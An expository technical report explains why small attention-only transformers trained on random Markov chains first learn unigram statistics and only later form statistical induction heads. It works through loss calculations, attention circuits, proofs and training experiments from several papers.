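# Why transformers learn unigram statistics before induction heads on in-context Markov chains

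## What is the task, and what are the three ways to predict?

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Large language models are transformers. They are useful partly because of in-context learning, which is the ability to continue a pattern that occurs only in the prompt, with no change to the network. Researchers have traced some of this ability to induction heads, circuits that find earlier occurrences of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed them.

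It is hard to watch such a circuit form in ordinary text, which contains many other patterns. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, proposed the much simpler task of predicting the next token in a sequence from a random Markov chain, where each token depends only on the one before it. The best predictor is a one-line formula, so the network's predictions can be compared with it at any point in training. Their small transformers started by treating all tokens as equally likely. They soon moved to predicting from how often each token had occurred in the sequence (its unigram statistics), stayed there for a long time, and then switched fairly abruptly to predicting from what had followed the current token before (its bigram statistics). A small but growing literature addresses why training goes through these stages and why it stays so long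 at the unigram stage.

### Prediction, loss and training

A transformer computes its predictions from the input and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, starting from small random values. It runs the network on a sequence and, at every position, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next. The cross-entropy loss measures the error as minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token, averaged over positions and sequences. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss is 0 if the network gives the correct token probability 1, ln 2 (0.693 nats) at probability 1/2, and 2.303 nats at 1/10.

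The training program then computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this thousands of times on fresh sequences. Each step depends only on the slope at the current weights, so training moves towards a much better setting some distance away only if the slope leads there.

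Inside the network, information travels from one position to another through attention. For the token at position n, an attention layer computes a score s(n, i) for every position i up to and including n, and turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

weight(n, i) = exp(s(n, i)) / Σ exp(s(n, j)), where the sum runs over all j ≤ n.

Position n then receives a weighted average of vectors, one from each position i. The score can depend on the tokens at n and i and on the distance between them. If all scores are equal, each position gets weight 1/n. If each vector also encodes only the token at its position, the average gives the frequency of each token so far. If the scores put all the weight on a few positions, the average covers only those. A second attention layer can average the results that the first layer wrote at each position. Most transformers also apply a small feedforward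 network at every position, but Edelman and colleagues found it unnecessary for their task and mainly used two-layer attention-only models.

A trained network can use information from its weights and from its context to make a prediction. For example, a model can store in its weights the fact that "u" usually follows "q" in English, because this was true throughout the training data. But if a character in a novel has an invented surname and works as a dentist, the model has to get that fact from the context. Researchers call these in-weights and in-context learning, and a language model does both at once.

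### A fresh chain for every sequence

A Markov chain over C tokens has a C × C transition matrix. Row i lists the probability of each next token when the current token is i, so each row sums to 1. The program draws a new matrix for each training sequence and generates N tokens from it. The model therefore can't learn a new sequence's transition probabilities in its weights during training.

The task draws each row of the chain's transition matrix independently from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes all lists of C non-negative numbers that sum to 1 equally likely, where C is the number of tokens. With two tokens, each row's chance of repeating the current token is uniform between 0 and 1. The first token comes from the chain's stationary distribution, the long-run share of each token, so no warm-up period distorts the frequencies. Edelman and colleagues worked mostly with two or three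 tokens and sequences of 100 tokens.

Storing a particular chain in the weights is useless here because that chain will not appear again. The weights can instead store the prior over matrices and a procedure for estimating a matrix from a sequence, since these apply to every chain. Memorising chains does help when the program draws them from a short fixed list, as in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024). Edelman and colleagues contrast their design with an earlier one in which all sequences came from a single chain and the network had to combine stored statistics with copying from the context. In their own task, the network can get statistics about the current chain only from the context.

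The loss cannot reach zero, because the next token is random even when the transition matrix is known. The expected loss cannot go below the chain's entropy rate.

### Three rules

In a blog post about their paper, Edelman and colleagues ask the reader to predict the next token in 101120211011112, a sequence generated by a Markov chain over the tokens 0, 1 and 2.

The uniform rule gives each token probability 1/3. With C possible tokens, its loss is ln C for any chain. The unigram rule uses how often each token has occurred. Token 1 has occurred nine times in fifteen, and tokens 0 and 2 three times each, so the rule gives 0.2 to 0, 0.6 to 1 and 0.2 to 2. This would be right if the tokens were independent draws, but they come from a Markov chain, so the next token depends on the current one, which is a 2. The bigram rule, in its simplest form, uses the tokens that followed earlier 2s. There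 are two earlier 2s, one followed by a 0 and one by a 1, so the rule gives 0.5 to 0, 0.5 to 1 and 0 to 2. The next token was in fact 0, to which the uniform rule had given 1/3, the unigram rule 0.2 and the bigram rule 0.5.

One such draw proves little, and the raw bigram rule has an obvious flaw. It gives probability zero to a 2 after a 2, on the strength of two observations, and if a 2 had come the loss would have been infinite. The remedy follows from the prior. Write c(i, j) for the number of times that token j has followed token i in the context, and r(i) for the total number of observed transitions out of i. If the true row is P(i, 1), …, P(i, C), the probability of the observed transitions out of i is the product of the terms P(i, j) raised to the power c(i, j). The flat prior multiplies this by a constant. After normalisation the result is again a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters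 c(i, j) + 1, and its mean is

P̂(i, j) = (c(i, j) + 1) / (r(i) + C).

This posterior mean minimizes expected cross-entropy loss when the transition probabilities are uncertain, so it is the optimal form of the bigram rule. It is equivalent to adding one imaginary observation of every transition. In the puzzle it gives 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. When r(i) is zero it gives 1/C, and the effect of the imaginary observations vanishes as real ones accumulate.

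The formula ignores the small amount of information that the first token carries about each row of the matrix. That token comes from the stationary distribution, which depends on every row. Edelman and colleagues note that the discrepancy becomes negligible as the context grows.

The unigram rule has no equally simple derivation. Its ideal version requires the distribution of stationary distributions implied by the flat prior on rows, which has no known simple expression for general C. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) approximates this distribution with another flat Dirichlet, which gives (n(j) + 1) / (n + C), where n(j) is the count of token j among the n tokens so far. Park and colleagues use the plain frequency n(j)/n. For long contexts, the two formulas give nearly the same prediction.

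Papers use different names for the unigram and bigram rules. Gibson and colleagues call them 1-Gen and 2-Gen, after one-point and two-point statistics, while Park and colleagues call them Uni-Inf and Bi-Inf, where "Inf" stands for inference from the context. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) uses the bigram rule without adding one to each count. Its estimates converge to the true transition probabilities as the sequence grows.

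For long contexts, no rule that looks at the last two or three tokens does better than the bigram rule on this task. Gibson and colleagues minimise the expected loss over predictors that condition on the two preceding tokens, and find that the best one is the transition matrix, which does not depend on the older token.

### What each rule costs

As the context grows, the unigram rule's prediction converges to the stationary distribution, and its loss converges to the entropy of that distribution. The bigram rule's prediction converges to the matrix row for the current token, and its loss converges to the average entropy of the rows, weighted by how often the chain visits each one. Gibson and colleagues show that the bigram loss in this limit never exceeds the unigram loss, and that the two are equal only when all rows of the matrix are the same.

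In an example chain with two tokens, A repeats with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.6. In the long run the chain must leave A as often as it leaves B, so the share of A times 0.1 equals the share of B times 0.4. The stationary distribution is therefore 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

- The uniform rule has a loss of ln 2 = 0.693.
- The unigram rule has a loss of −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.500.
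- The bigram rule has a loss of 0.325 after an A and 0.673 after a B, which makes 0.8 × 0.325 + 0.2 × 0.673 = 0.395.

The unigram rule thus obtains about 65 per cent of the reduction in loss possible on this chain, without using token order. After an A, it predicts A with probability 0.8 when the true probability is 0.9, which adds little to its loss. After a B, it still predicts A with probability 0.8, but the true probability is 0.4, and its average loss there is 1.055, much worse than guessing. Nearly three quarters of the difference in loss between the unigram and bigram rules comes from the one fifth of positions that hold a B.

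In a two-token chain, how much the current token matters depends on the probability of an A after an A minus the probability of an A after a B, which here is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. This difference equals the sum of the two staying probabilities minus 1, and it is the transition matrix's second eigenvalue (the first is always 1).

If both tokens instead repeat with probability 0.9, the second eigenvalue rises to 0.8 and the next token is more predictable than before. But A and B each take up half of every long sequence, so counting them doesn't help predict the next token. The unigram rule has the same loss as the uniform rule, 0.693, while the bigram rule's loss drops to 0.325. The unigram and uniform rules have equal loss whenever the columns of the transition matrix, as well as its rows, sum to 1. With two tokens, this means that both have the same probability of repeating. These matrices, called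 doubly stochastic, are useful in experiments because they give chains without unigram signal. If the rows are identical, the tokens are independent draws and the unigram rule is optimal.

The training data contain a mixture of all of these, so the course of training depends on the average over the prior. For two tokens, this average can be calculated exactly. The averages below were calculated for this report from the two long-context formulas.

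Let p and q be the probabilities of leaving A and leaving B, both uniform between 0 and 1, and let H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x). The share of A is x = q/(p + q). Its density is 1/(2x²) for x above one half, with the mirror image below, so the average unigram loss is

∫ H(x)/x² dx from 1/2 to 1 = 2 ln 2 − π²/12 ≈ 0.564.

The bigram loss for a given chain is (q H(p) + p H(q))/(p + q). The two terms have the same average, and integrating over q first gives

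2 ∫ H(p) [1 − p ln(1 + 1/p)] dp from 0 to 1 = π²/9 + 1/6 − (2/3) ln 2 (1 + ln 2) ≈ 0.481.

The second integral is needed because the loss per token is a little lower than the average entropy of a single row drawn from the prior, which is exactly 0.500. A chain spends more time on tokens it seldom leaves, and the rows for those tokens tend to be more predictable.

| Two-token chain, long context | Uniform rule | Unigram rule | Bigram rule |
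|---|---|---|---|
| Staying probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.395 |
| Staying probabilities 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Staying probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 (identical rows) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Average over the flat prior | 0.693 | 0.564 | 0.481 |

On average, the unigram rule achieves 0.129 of the possible 0.212 nats of improvement over the uniform rule, or about 61 per cent. Many papers plot the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true next-token distribution, which is the cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value. With a long enough context, the uniform rule would be at 0.212 on these plots, the unigram rule at 0.083 and the bigram rule at zero.

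At realistic context lengths, none of the rules quite reaches its limit, and the bigram rule falls further short than the others because it has more to estimate. By a standard approximation, its excess loss is about C(C − 1)/(2N) nats, where C is the number of distinct tokens and N is the context length. For two tokens and a context of 100, that is only 0.01 nats. The number of distinct tokens matters much more than the context length. Edelman and colleagues estimate that N has to grow roughly as the square of C, and Gibson and colleagues found that with ten tokens, the bigram rule came close to the optimum only at lengths around 10,000.

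More tokens also weaken the unigram rule, for a different reason. The long-run share of token j is a weighted average, over all C rows, of the probability of moving to j. Those C probabilities are independent draws, so their average varies little when C is large, and the shares are all close to 1/C. For large C, the unigram rule's advantage over the uniform rule shrinks roughly as 1/(2C) nats. Individual rows stay uneven, with an average entropy of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/C, which is below ln C by an amount that tends to about 0.42 nats. At ten tokens, the 1/(2C) estimate gives the unigram rule only about an eighth of the possible reduction, compared with 61 per cent at two.

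Edelman and colleagues cite *Circular Law Theorem for Random Markov Matrices* (Bordenave, Caputo and Chafaï, 2008) for the convergence of the stationary distribution to the uniform one, which appears there as an open question. The averaging argument still makes this convergence very plausible, and the effect showed up when Edelman and colleagues trained on eight tokens. They had to lengthen the sequences from 100 to 200 before the unigram and uniform rules were far enough apart for a unigram phase to be visible.

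### In what sense the unigram rule is simpler

Explanations of the learning order often appeal to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient training to find simple predictors before complex ones. "Simple" can mean several things here.

The unigram rule is simpler than the bigram rule in three senses. First, it estimates fewer numbers from the context. With C possible tokens, the unigram rule estimates C − 1 free numbers and the bigram rule estimates C(C − 1), so with ten tokens they estimate 9 and 90. Second, it needs less depth. One attention layer that averages over the context is enough for the unigram rule, while the bigram rule takes two layers working together, a circuit that Edelman and colleagues call a statistical induction head. Third, it needs smaller weights. In the simplified two-layer model that Edelman and colleagues use for their theory, setting all the first layer's positional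 weights to zero and making all the second layer's weights equal gives the unigram rule. The bigram rule emerges only as one positional weight grows large. In this sense, a network that starts with small weights is already close to the unigram rule before training.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) offers a more general definition. It treats learning as compression, where the total description includes both the predictor and the data described with its help. It argues that a learner should move to a more complex predictor only when this shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the predictor. This fits the sequence from uniform to unigram to bigram well enough. However, the paper's prediction concerns the amount of training data, which is unlimited in the Markov task, so the theory does not by itself explain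 why a network should spend thousands of training steps on the unigram rule.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a paper on the training algorithm Muon, uses another notion of simplicity, in which few parts of the network are active. In simplified attention models under ordinary gradient training, the weights of one attention head grow at a time while the others stay near zero. A simplified version of Muon removes this effect. On this view, simplicity depends at least partly on the training algorithm, and a network might learn the same two rules differently under another algorithm.

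The unigram rule is simpler than the bigram rule in the statistics it uses, the depth it needs and its weights. This makes it hard to test whether simplicity explains why a network learns the unigram rule first. Any of these differences could be responsible, or the cause could just be the large share of the loss that the rule removes when there are only two tokens.

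## Why does the bigram rule need two attention layers?

One attention layer with equal scores is enough for the unigram rule. Given the nine-token sequence B A B A A B A B A, it weights each position by 1/9 and predicts that the tenth token is A with probability 5/9 and B with probability 4/9.

Gibson and colleagues found this computation in networks at the unigram stage of training. They replaced the vector carried by each internal connection, one connection at a time, with its average over many sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. In the circuit that remained, the first attention layer averages almost evenly over the context and a feedforward block turns the average into a prediction, with essentially no contribution from the current token.

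The current token is A. The earlier As are at positions 2, 4, 5 and 7, and the tokens right after them are B, A, B and B. The bigram rule in its simplest form therefore gives B a probability of 3/4, whereas the unigram rule gives it 4/9. To compute the 3/4, the last position has to average over only positions 3, 5, 6 and 8.

### Where a single layer fails

Position 3 matters because an A comes just before it. But before any attention layer runs, position 3 holds only its own token, B, and its place in the sequence. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the continuation and the later query token start with no information in common. A single layer's scores depend only on the two tokens and the distance between them, so the layer can't distinguish a B that follows an A from a B that follows a B.

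Attending to the earlier As doesn't help the layer, because the average of four As is just an A, which gives no information about what came next. Attending at a fixed distance doesn't help either, because the positions of the As vary from sequence to sequence.

A large enough one-layer network could get around this. With one attention head for each distance back from the last position, it could collect the whole sequence there and leave a feedforward block to compute the prediction. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, study the task of outputting the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. They prove that in a one-layer transformer that always gets this right, the number of heads times the vector length times the bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length.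 With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector length are enough, and the precision need only grow with the logarithm of the sequence length.

The proof shows that a small one-layer transformer would let two people solve a communication problem with an impossibly short message. Alice holds a string of k bits, and Bob holds a number between 1 and k and wants to know the bit at that place. Only Alice may send a message, and since she doesn't know Bob's number, she has to send at least k bits. The problem can be written as a sequence with a marker before each of Alice's bits. The marker is a question mark before the bit Bob wants and a 0 before every other bit. The sequence ends with another question mark, so the correct next token is the bit Bob wants. In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the last position is one sum divided by another, and both sums split into a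 part that depends on Alice's bits and a part that depends on Bob's markers. Alice could send her parts of the sums for each head, and Bob could finish the calculation. If the network were small enough, this message would be shorter than k bits, which is impossible. The argument fails for two layers because the first layer can mix each marker into the vector of the bit after it, and then the sums no longer split.

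In this sequence the final question mark has only one earlier occurrence, so copying the latest continuation gives the same answer as averaging over all of them. The bound therefore also applies to a network that computes the bigram rule exactly on every possible sequence. It doesn't rule out a small one-layer network that does well on average over random chains. It also rules out little at the sizes used in experiments. The vectors in the networks of Edelman and colleagues had 16 entries of 32 bits each, or 512 bits in total, which is already more than their sequence length of 100.

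The evidence for networks of that size comes from training. Edelman and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on the Markov task for eight times as long as usual, and the loss never fell noticeably below that of the unigram rule. The result was the same with and without feedforward blocks, and with absolute or relative position encodings.

### The circuit, step by step

The first layer can give every position a copy of the token before it. The second layer can then look for positions whose copy matches the current token.

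Edelman and colleagues construct weights that implement the bigram rule with one head per attention layer and no feedforward layers. With C distinct tokens, each position has a vector made of three blocks of C numbers. The first block represents the position's own token, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 elsewhere. The other two blocks start as all zeros.

1. The first layer ignores the tokens and scores positions by distance alone. The position one step back gets a score of δ and every other position gets 0. If δ is large, almost all the weight goes to the previous token, and the layer writes a copy of it into the second block. This is previous-token attention.
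2. The second layer compares the first block of the current position with the second block of every position i. The score is β if the copy at i equals the current token and 0 if it does not. The layer then averages the first blocks of all positions with the resulting weights, and writes the average into the third block. This is matching attention.
3. The output step reads the third block, which for large δ and β holds the frequencies of the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

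The δ needed to focus attention on the previous token grows with the length of the context. At position n, the previous token's weight is e^δ / (e^δ + n − 1). At position 100, a δ of 1 gives the previous token less than 3% of the weight, and a δ of about 4.6 gives it half.

The rows below show the weights from the last position in the example sequence. The first row is for equal scores, the second is for a very large β, and the third is for e^β = 5, which gives a match five times the weight of a non-match.

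| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | B | A | B | A | A | B | A | B | A |
| Copy of previous token | (B) | B | A | B | A | A | B | A | B |
| Weight, equal scores | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Weight, strict matching | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Weight, soft matching | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

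Strict matching puts a quarter of the weight on each of B, A, B and B, so B gets 3/4 in total. Position 1 has no previous token, so it attends to itself and copies its own token. This makes no difference here, but if the first token were A, it would add one false match.

Muşat and colleagues found much the same structure in trained weights. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer to label a query item, given a list of item-label pairs that included it. In the first layer, the largest weights made each position attend to and copy from the one before it. In the second, they matched the query item against those copies. For a simplified version of the model, they proved that training from zero can change only 19 independent numbers, however large the network is. Three of the 19 became large, one each for copying, matching and reading out the answer. When they held the other 16 at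 zero, the circuit still formed, slightly faster.

### Copying one continuation and averaging over all of them

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, described the original induction head. This head has the same two-layer wiring, but it copies the token that followed one earlier occurrence of the current token, typically the most recent. In the example, the most recent earlier A is at position 7, so this head would put all its weight on position 8 and predict B.

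Copying works well when text repeats itself, such as when a name recurs. But in a random Markov chain, each continuation is one draw from the current token's row of the transition matrix. If the row gives A probability 0.3 and B probability 0.7, copying predicts A 30 per cent of the time, however long the context is. The statistical induction head averages over all earlier occurrences of the current token, so its estimate of the row improves as they accumulate.

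### How much two layers can represent

Ekbote, Makkuva and colleagues (2025) prove in *What One Cannot, Two Can* that two layers with one head each are enough for the strict bigram rule and its versions with longer memory. The best earlier construction with one head per layer needed three layers. The new construction uses a feedforward block and layer normalisation (a rescaling of each position's vector), and its error shrinks as 1/N, where N is the sequence length. The attention-only construction for first-order chains was already known, so the theorem mostly adds results for longer memory. It proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't establish whether gradient training finds them.

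Two attention layers can also implement the bigram rule without matching. In a circuit described by Gibson and colleagues, the first layer again fetches the previous token, but a feedforward block then gives every pair of neighbouring tokens its own code. The second layer averages these codes evenly over the context, and a second feedforward block computes the prediction from that average and the current token. They found this circuit in networks that had memorised a fixed list of chains, and showed that with suitable sizes it can also carry out the bigram rule on new chains. The code has to be nonlinear, because the average of a linear code would contain only single-token frequencies.

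### Neither half works alone

Each half of the statistical induction head depends on the other. If previous-token attention is in place but β is zero, every position has a correct copy of its previous token, but the second layer gives all positions equal weight, so the model still predicts with the unigram rule.

Now suppose matching attention is in place but δ is zero. The first layer averages evenly, so the copy at position i is a blend of all the tokens up to i. The second layer then gives more weight to positions where A makes up a larger share of the tokens so far, which has little to do with what follows an A. In the example, this share is highest at position 5, at 3/5. With e^β = 5, the predicted probability of B falls to 0.37. As β grows without limit, the weight on position 5 and the predicted probability of A both approach 1. In a long sequence, the shares converge, so the scores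 are nearly equal and the output is again close to the unigram rule.

| Probability of B in the example | Matching off (β = 0) | Matching on (e^β = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token attention off (δ = 0) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Previous-token attention on (δ very large) | 0.44 | 0.64 |

The optimal form of the bigram rule, which adds one to each count, gives B a probability of 0.67, and only the two halves together come close to that value.

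Gibson and colleagues make this precise by simplifying a two-layer attention-only network until only δ and β matter, then expanding its loss around the unigram rule, where both are zero. In a first approximation, the leading term that lowers the loss is proportional to the product βδ. If both strengths are 0.01, the product is 0.0001, so small changes barely lower the loss. A more careful calculation shows that each half also lowers the loss very slightly by itself, by an amount that tends to zero as the context grows. The gradient towards the full circuit is therefore very small near the unigram rule.

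### What the circuit computes when matching is soft

In a trained network β is finite, so positions that don't match still get some weight. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out what the circuit computes in that case. For first-order chains the result is simple. Suppose that r of the n positions match. Every position contributes a weight of 1, and the matching ones contribute an extra γ = e^β − 1. The prediction is therefore a mixture of the two rules:

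prediction = (γr × bigram + n × unigram) / (γr + n),

where "bigram" is the rule without added counts. In the example with e^β = 5, the bigram rule gets 16/25 of the mixture and the unigram rule 9/25, which gives B the probability 0.64. Older statistical language models used similar mixtures, known as Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, but with fixed proportions. Here the proportions depend on the sequence. If the current token has not occurred before, r is zero and the circuit falls back on the unigram rule by itself.

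The mixture can also be a drawback. Since r and n grow together, a fixed β leaves some of the unigram rule in the prediction however long the context is, and leaves the most after rare tokens. In the chain with staying probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, where A makes up 0.8 of the sequence, a circuit with e^β = 5 gives the bigram rule 76 per cent of the mixture after an A but only 44 per cent after a B, where the unigram rule is least accurate.

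The same formula shows how soft matching can help. Dividing it through by γ turns the unigram part into imaginary observations, n(j)/γ of them for a token j that has occurred n(j) times. The optimal bigram rule adds exactly one imaginary observation for each token. D'Angelo and colleagues give an approximate value of β at which soft matching adds one on average, and for first-order chains it satisfies e^β ≈ 1 + N/C. With two tokens and a context of 100, e^β should be about 50, or β about 3.9. Soft matching doesn't match the optimal rule exactly, because it adds more for tokens that are common in the context.

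A beginning-of-sequence token, a symbol that many language models place before the first token, can make the prediction exactly optimal. D'Angelo and colleagues give it a vector with 1/C in each token's place and let it receive attention that doesn't depend on the current token. If it gets as much weight as C matches, it adds one imaginary observation of each token. In the example, with strict matching, it counts as two matches alongside the four real ones. B then gets 3/6 from the real matches and 1/6 from the special token, for the optimal total of 2/3.

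To see whether training finds these solutions, D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on chains with five tokens, where the next token depends on the previous two. Networks trained without the special token spread their attention over partial as well as full matches, while those trained with it attended to full matches and gave a fixed share of attention to the special token. Both came close to the optimal predictor, but a hand-built circuit with a very large β and no special token did badly on short contexts. The experiments don't include first-order chains, and the best value of β for a given prior is still an open question.

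*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports similar soft matching in a 7-billion-parameter language model on prose. Relative to what the head usually gives at that distance, a position after a two-token match with the current context gets more than twice as much attention as one after a single-token match. However, classic induction accounts for under two per cent of the model's attention, and the study disabled no heads, so the model's predictions may not depend on it much.

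Soft matching also means that a continuous path of weights joins the unigram rule to the bigram rule, and in long contexts the expected loss never rises along it. The path starts with δ and β at zero, where the circuit gives the unigram prediction. Raising δ first leaves the output and the loss unchanged, because the second layer still averages evenly. Raising β then moves the prediction after each token steadily from the stationary distribution towards the true row of the transition matrix. The loss falls throughout this step, because cross-entropy is convex in the mixing proportion and lowest at the true row.

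## What stages do trained transformers pass through?

During training, the loss drops, barely changes for a long time, and then drops again. The network could instead improve at an even pace, since the loss need not rise anywhere between the unigram rule and the bigram rule.

### The founding experiment

Edelman and colleagues trained their two-layer attention-only transformers on chains over two or three tokens, with 100 tokens per sequence and a vector of 16 numbers at each position. Learned weights called relative position embeddings let the attention scores depend on the distance between two positions. They trained with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, using a learning rate of 0.00003 and 64 sequences per update. The published curves cover about 125,000 sequences, or roughly 2,000 updates, and a run took less than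 ten minutes on one consumer graphics card.

The training loss averaged over all positions, but the reported measurements come only from the last one, where the network has the most context. This makes the stages easier to see, because near the start of a sequence even the optimal bigram rule has few transitions to count.

The test loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true row of the transition matrix and the network's prediction. For two distributions p and q over the tokens,

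KL(p‖q) = Σ p(j) ln(p(j) / q(j)).

The KL divergence is zero when p and q agree, and large when q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under p. The test loss can't reach zero because even the optimal bigram rule has to estimate a row of the transition matrix from 100 tokens, which adds about 0.01 nats to the loss with a vocabulary of two tokens and 0.03 with three.

Throughout training, Edelman and colleagues also compared the network's predictions with those of the uniform, unigram and bigram rules on the same sequences. To see which rule the network resembled, they measured the KL divergence KL(p ‖ q), with each rule as p and the network as q.

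For example, suppose a chain repeats A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.6, and the current token is B. In a long sequence, the unigram rule gives A a probability of 0.8, the bigram rule 0.4 and the uniform rule 0.5. If the network predicts A with probability 0.75, its distance is 0.007 from the unigram rule, 0.144 from the uniform rule and 0.274 from the bigram rule. The plotted curves show these distances averaged over many chains.

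With two tokens and long contexts, the averages over the flat prior can be calculated from the same formulas as the average losses whenever the network follows one of the rules exactly.

| The network's output follows | Distance from the uniform rule | Distance from the unigram rule | Distance from the bigram rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| the uniform rule | 0 | 0.129 | 0.212 |
| the unigram rule | 0.193 | 0 | 0.083 |
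| the bigram rule | 0.347 | 0.111 | 0 |

When a network moves from the uniform rule to the unigram rule, its distance from the bigram rule falls by more than half, even though it has learned nothing about transitions. A drop in that distance is therefore weak evidence on its own that the network has learned the bigram rule. A rise in its distance from the unigram rule, after that distance has fallen to near zero, is a clearer sign of the later switch.

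The measured unigram and bigram distances both fell quickly at first, but the unigram distance reached a much lower value. The test loss dropped to the level of the unigram rule and then improved only slightly for a long period. When the loss dropped a second time, the bigram distance fell, the unigram distance rose, and the loss ended close to the optimum. In the run with three tokens, the induction head formed after about 92,000 sequences (about 1,400 updates), and the network spent most of that time near the unigram rule.

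### Attention before and after the second drop

The attention weights changed along with the loss. After 3,000 sequences in the two-token run, the first layer spread its attention about evenly over 100 positions, giving each distance a weight of about 0.01. After 64,000 sequences, the largest weights were only a few hundredths, but by 127,000 the weight on the previous token was close to 1. In the second layer of the three-token network, attention from a final 2 started out even and later concentrated on the tokens that had followed earlier 2s. These final patterns are the previous-token attention and matching attention of the statistical induction head.

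Shortly before the second drop in loss, the first layer unexpectedly began to favour positions an odd number of steps back, such as one, three and five, although only the position one step back is useful. So the weights were already changing systematically while the loss barely moved.

The second-layer maps are harder to interpret because, as Edelman and colleagues point out in their preprint, that layer's attention depends on what the first layer has written. The same second-layer weights can give very different maps before and after previous-token attention forms, so an even map during the plateau doesn't show that the matching weights are still absent.

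### Checks on the result

Most of the published curves come from a single run. To check that these runs were typical, Edelman and colleagues trained ten three-token networks with different random seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the training sequences. All ten showed the same two drops, though the length of the plateau varied slightly. Averaging the ten runs would blur the second drop, because the networks reached it at different times.

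The networks were also tested during training on two special kinds of chain: those whose tokens were drawn independently and those with no unigram signal. A network using the unigram rule should do well on the first kind and badly on the second, whereas the uniform rule does badly on both and the bigram rule does well on both.

The loss on independent tokens should also rise slightly when the network switches from the unigram rule to the bigram rule, because on these tokens the rules differ only in that the bigram rule has more numbers to estimate. With three possible tokens and sequences of length 100, the excess loss is about 0.03 nats for the bigram rule and 0.01 for the unigram rule. Edelman and colleagues plot the loss curves for both test sets, but comment only that the loss on ordinary test sequences quickly fell to the unigram level.

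The stages also appeared in the eight-token runs with sequences of 200 tokens. At length 100, the loss plateaued before the last drop too, but the plateau was hard to identify as a unigram stage because the unigram and uniform losses are close. By a rough estimate, the unigram rule beats the uniform rule by about 0.06 nats in the long run with eight tokens, but estimating seven frequencies from 100 tokens adds about 0.035 nats to its loss. That leaves a gap of about 0.03 nats, compared with 0.045 at length 200.

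They added a feedforward block after each attention layer and trained on three tokens. The curves were slightly noisier, but the stages and the attention patterns were the same.

### What changed between the preprint and the conference version

Edelman and colleagues released the preprint in February 2024 and presented the final version as a poster at NeurIPS later that year. Both versions have the same settings for the main transformer runs and the same claim of three stages.

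The largest change between the preprint and the conference version is in the simplified model used for the theory. In the preprint, this model moved to the bigram rule and spent "significantly less time, if any" on the unigram rule. In the conference version, it goes through two stages, as the transformer does. The conference version also passes the first layer's weights through a softmax, which makes attention weights positive and sum to 1, and lowers the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.0003. Neither version tests these changes separately, so it is unclear which of them produced the unigram plateau. A model that can express both rules can still show little or no unigram stage, depending on how it is set up and trained.

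The other differences are smaller:

- The preprint explains the longer sequences in the eight-token run by the gap between the unigram and bigram rules, and the conference version by the gap between the unigram and uniform rules. By the approximations above, both gaps grow with length, but the gap to the uniform rule is the smaller one and so the more likely obstacle.
- The conference text puts the failed one-layer runs at ten times the usual length. The caption in both versions puts them at eight times, which fits the plotted axis of about a million sequences.
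- Both versions report that the second layer learns before the first. The preprint adds that the evidence for this in transformers, as opposed to the simplified model, is "not so clear", and the conference version drops this qualification.
- The run with feedforward blocks in a two-layer network is new in the conference version.

Edelman and colleagues also redesigned the experiment that varies the unigram signal, and replaced the loss function in their proofs with the cross-entropy loss used in training.

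### The same stages with ten tokens

Gibson and colleagues found the same order in 2026 in a larger network. It used ten tokens, sequences of length 256, vectors of 64 numbers and a feedforward block after each of its two attention layers. They trained it on a fixed list of between 8 and 1,024 chains, for up to a million updates of 128 sequences each. With short lists, the network went on to memorise the chains. With 1,024 chains, it first settled near the unigram rule, then dropped abruptly to the loss of the bigram rule. They measured the network's distance from each rule much as Edelman and colleagues did, but averaged over all positions and over both training chains and new ones.

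Their main addition is a set of numbers that summarise the attention maps, so that the internal change can be tracked through a whole run:

- The previous-token score is the average share of attention that a position gives to the token just before it. With even attention over 256 positions it would be about 0.02, and with perfect previous-token attention it would be 1.
- The matching score is the share of attention that goes to positions whose preceding token equals the current one. Even attention already gives about 0.1 with ten tokens, since roughly one position in ten matches by chance. Perfect matching gives 1.
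- The effective number of positions is the exponential of the entropy of the attention weights. It is 256 if a layer attends evenly to the whole sequence, 4 if it splits its attention equally between four positions, and 1 if it attends to a single position.

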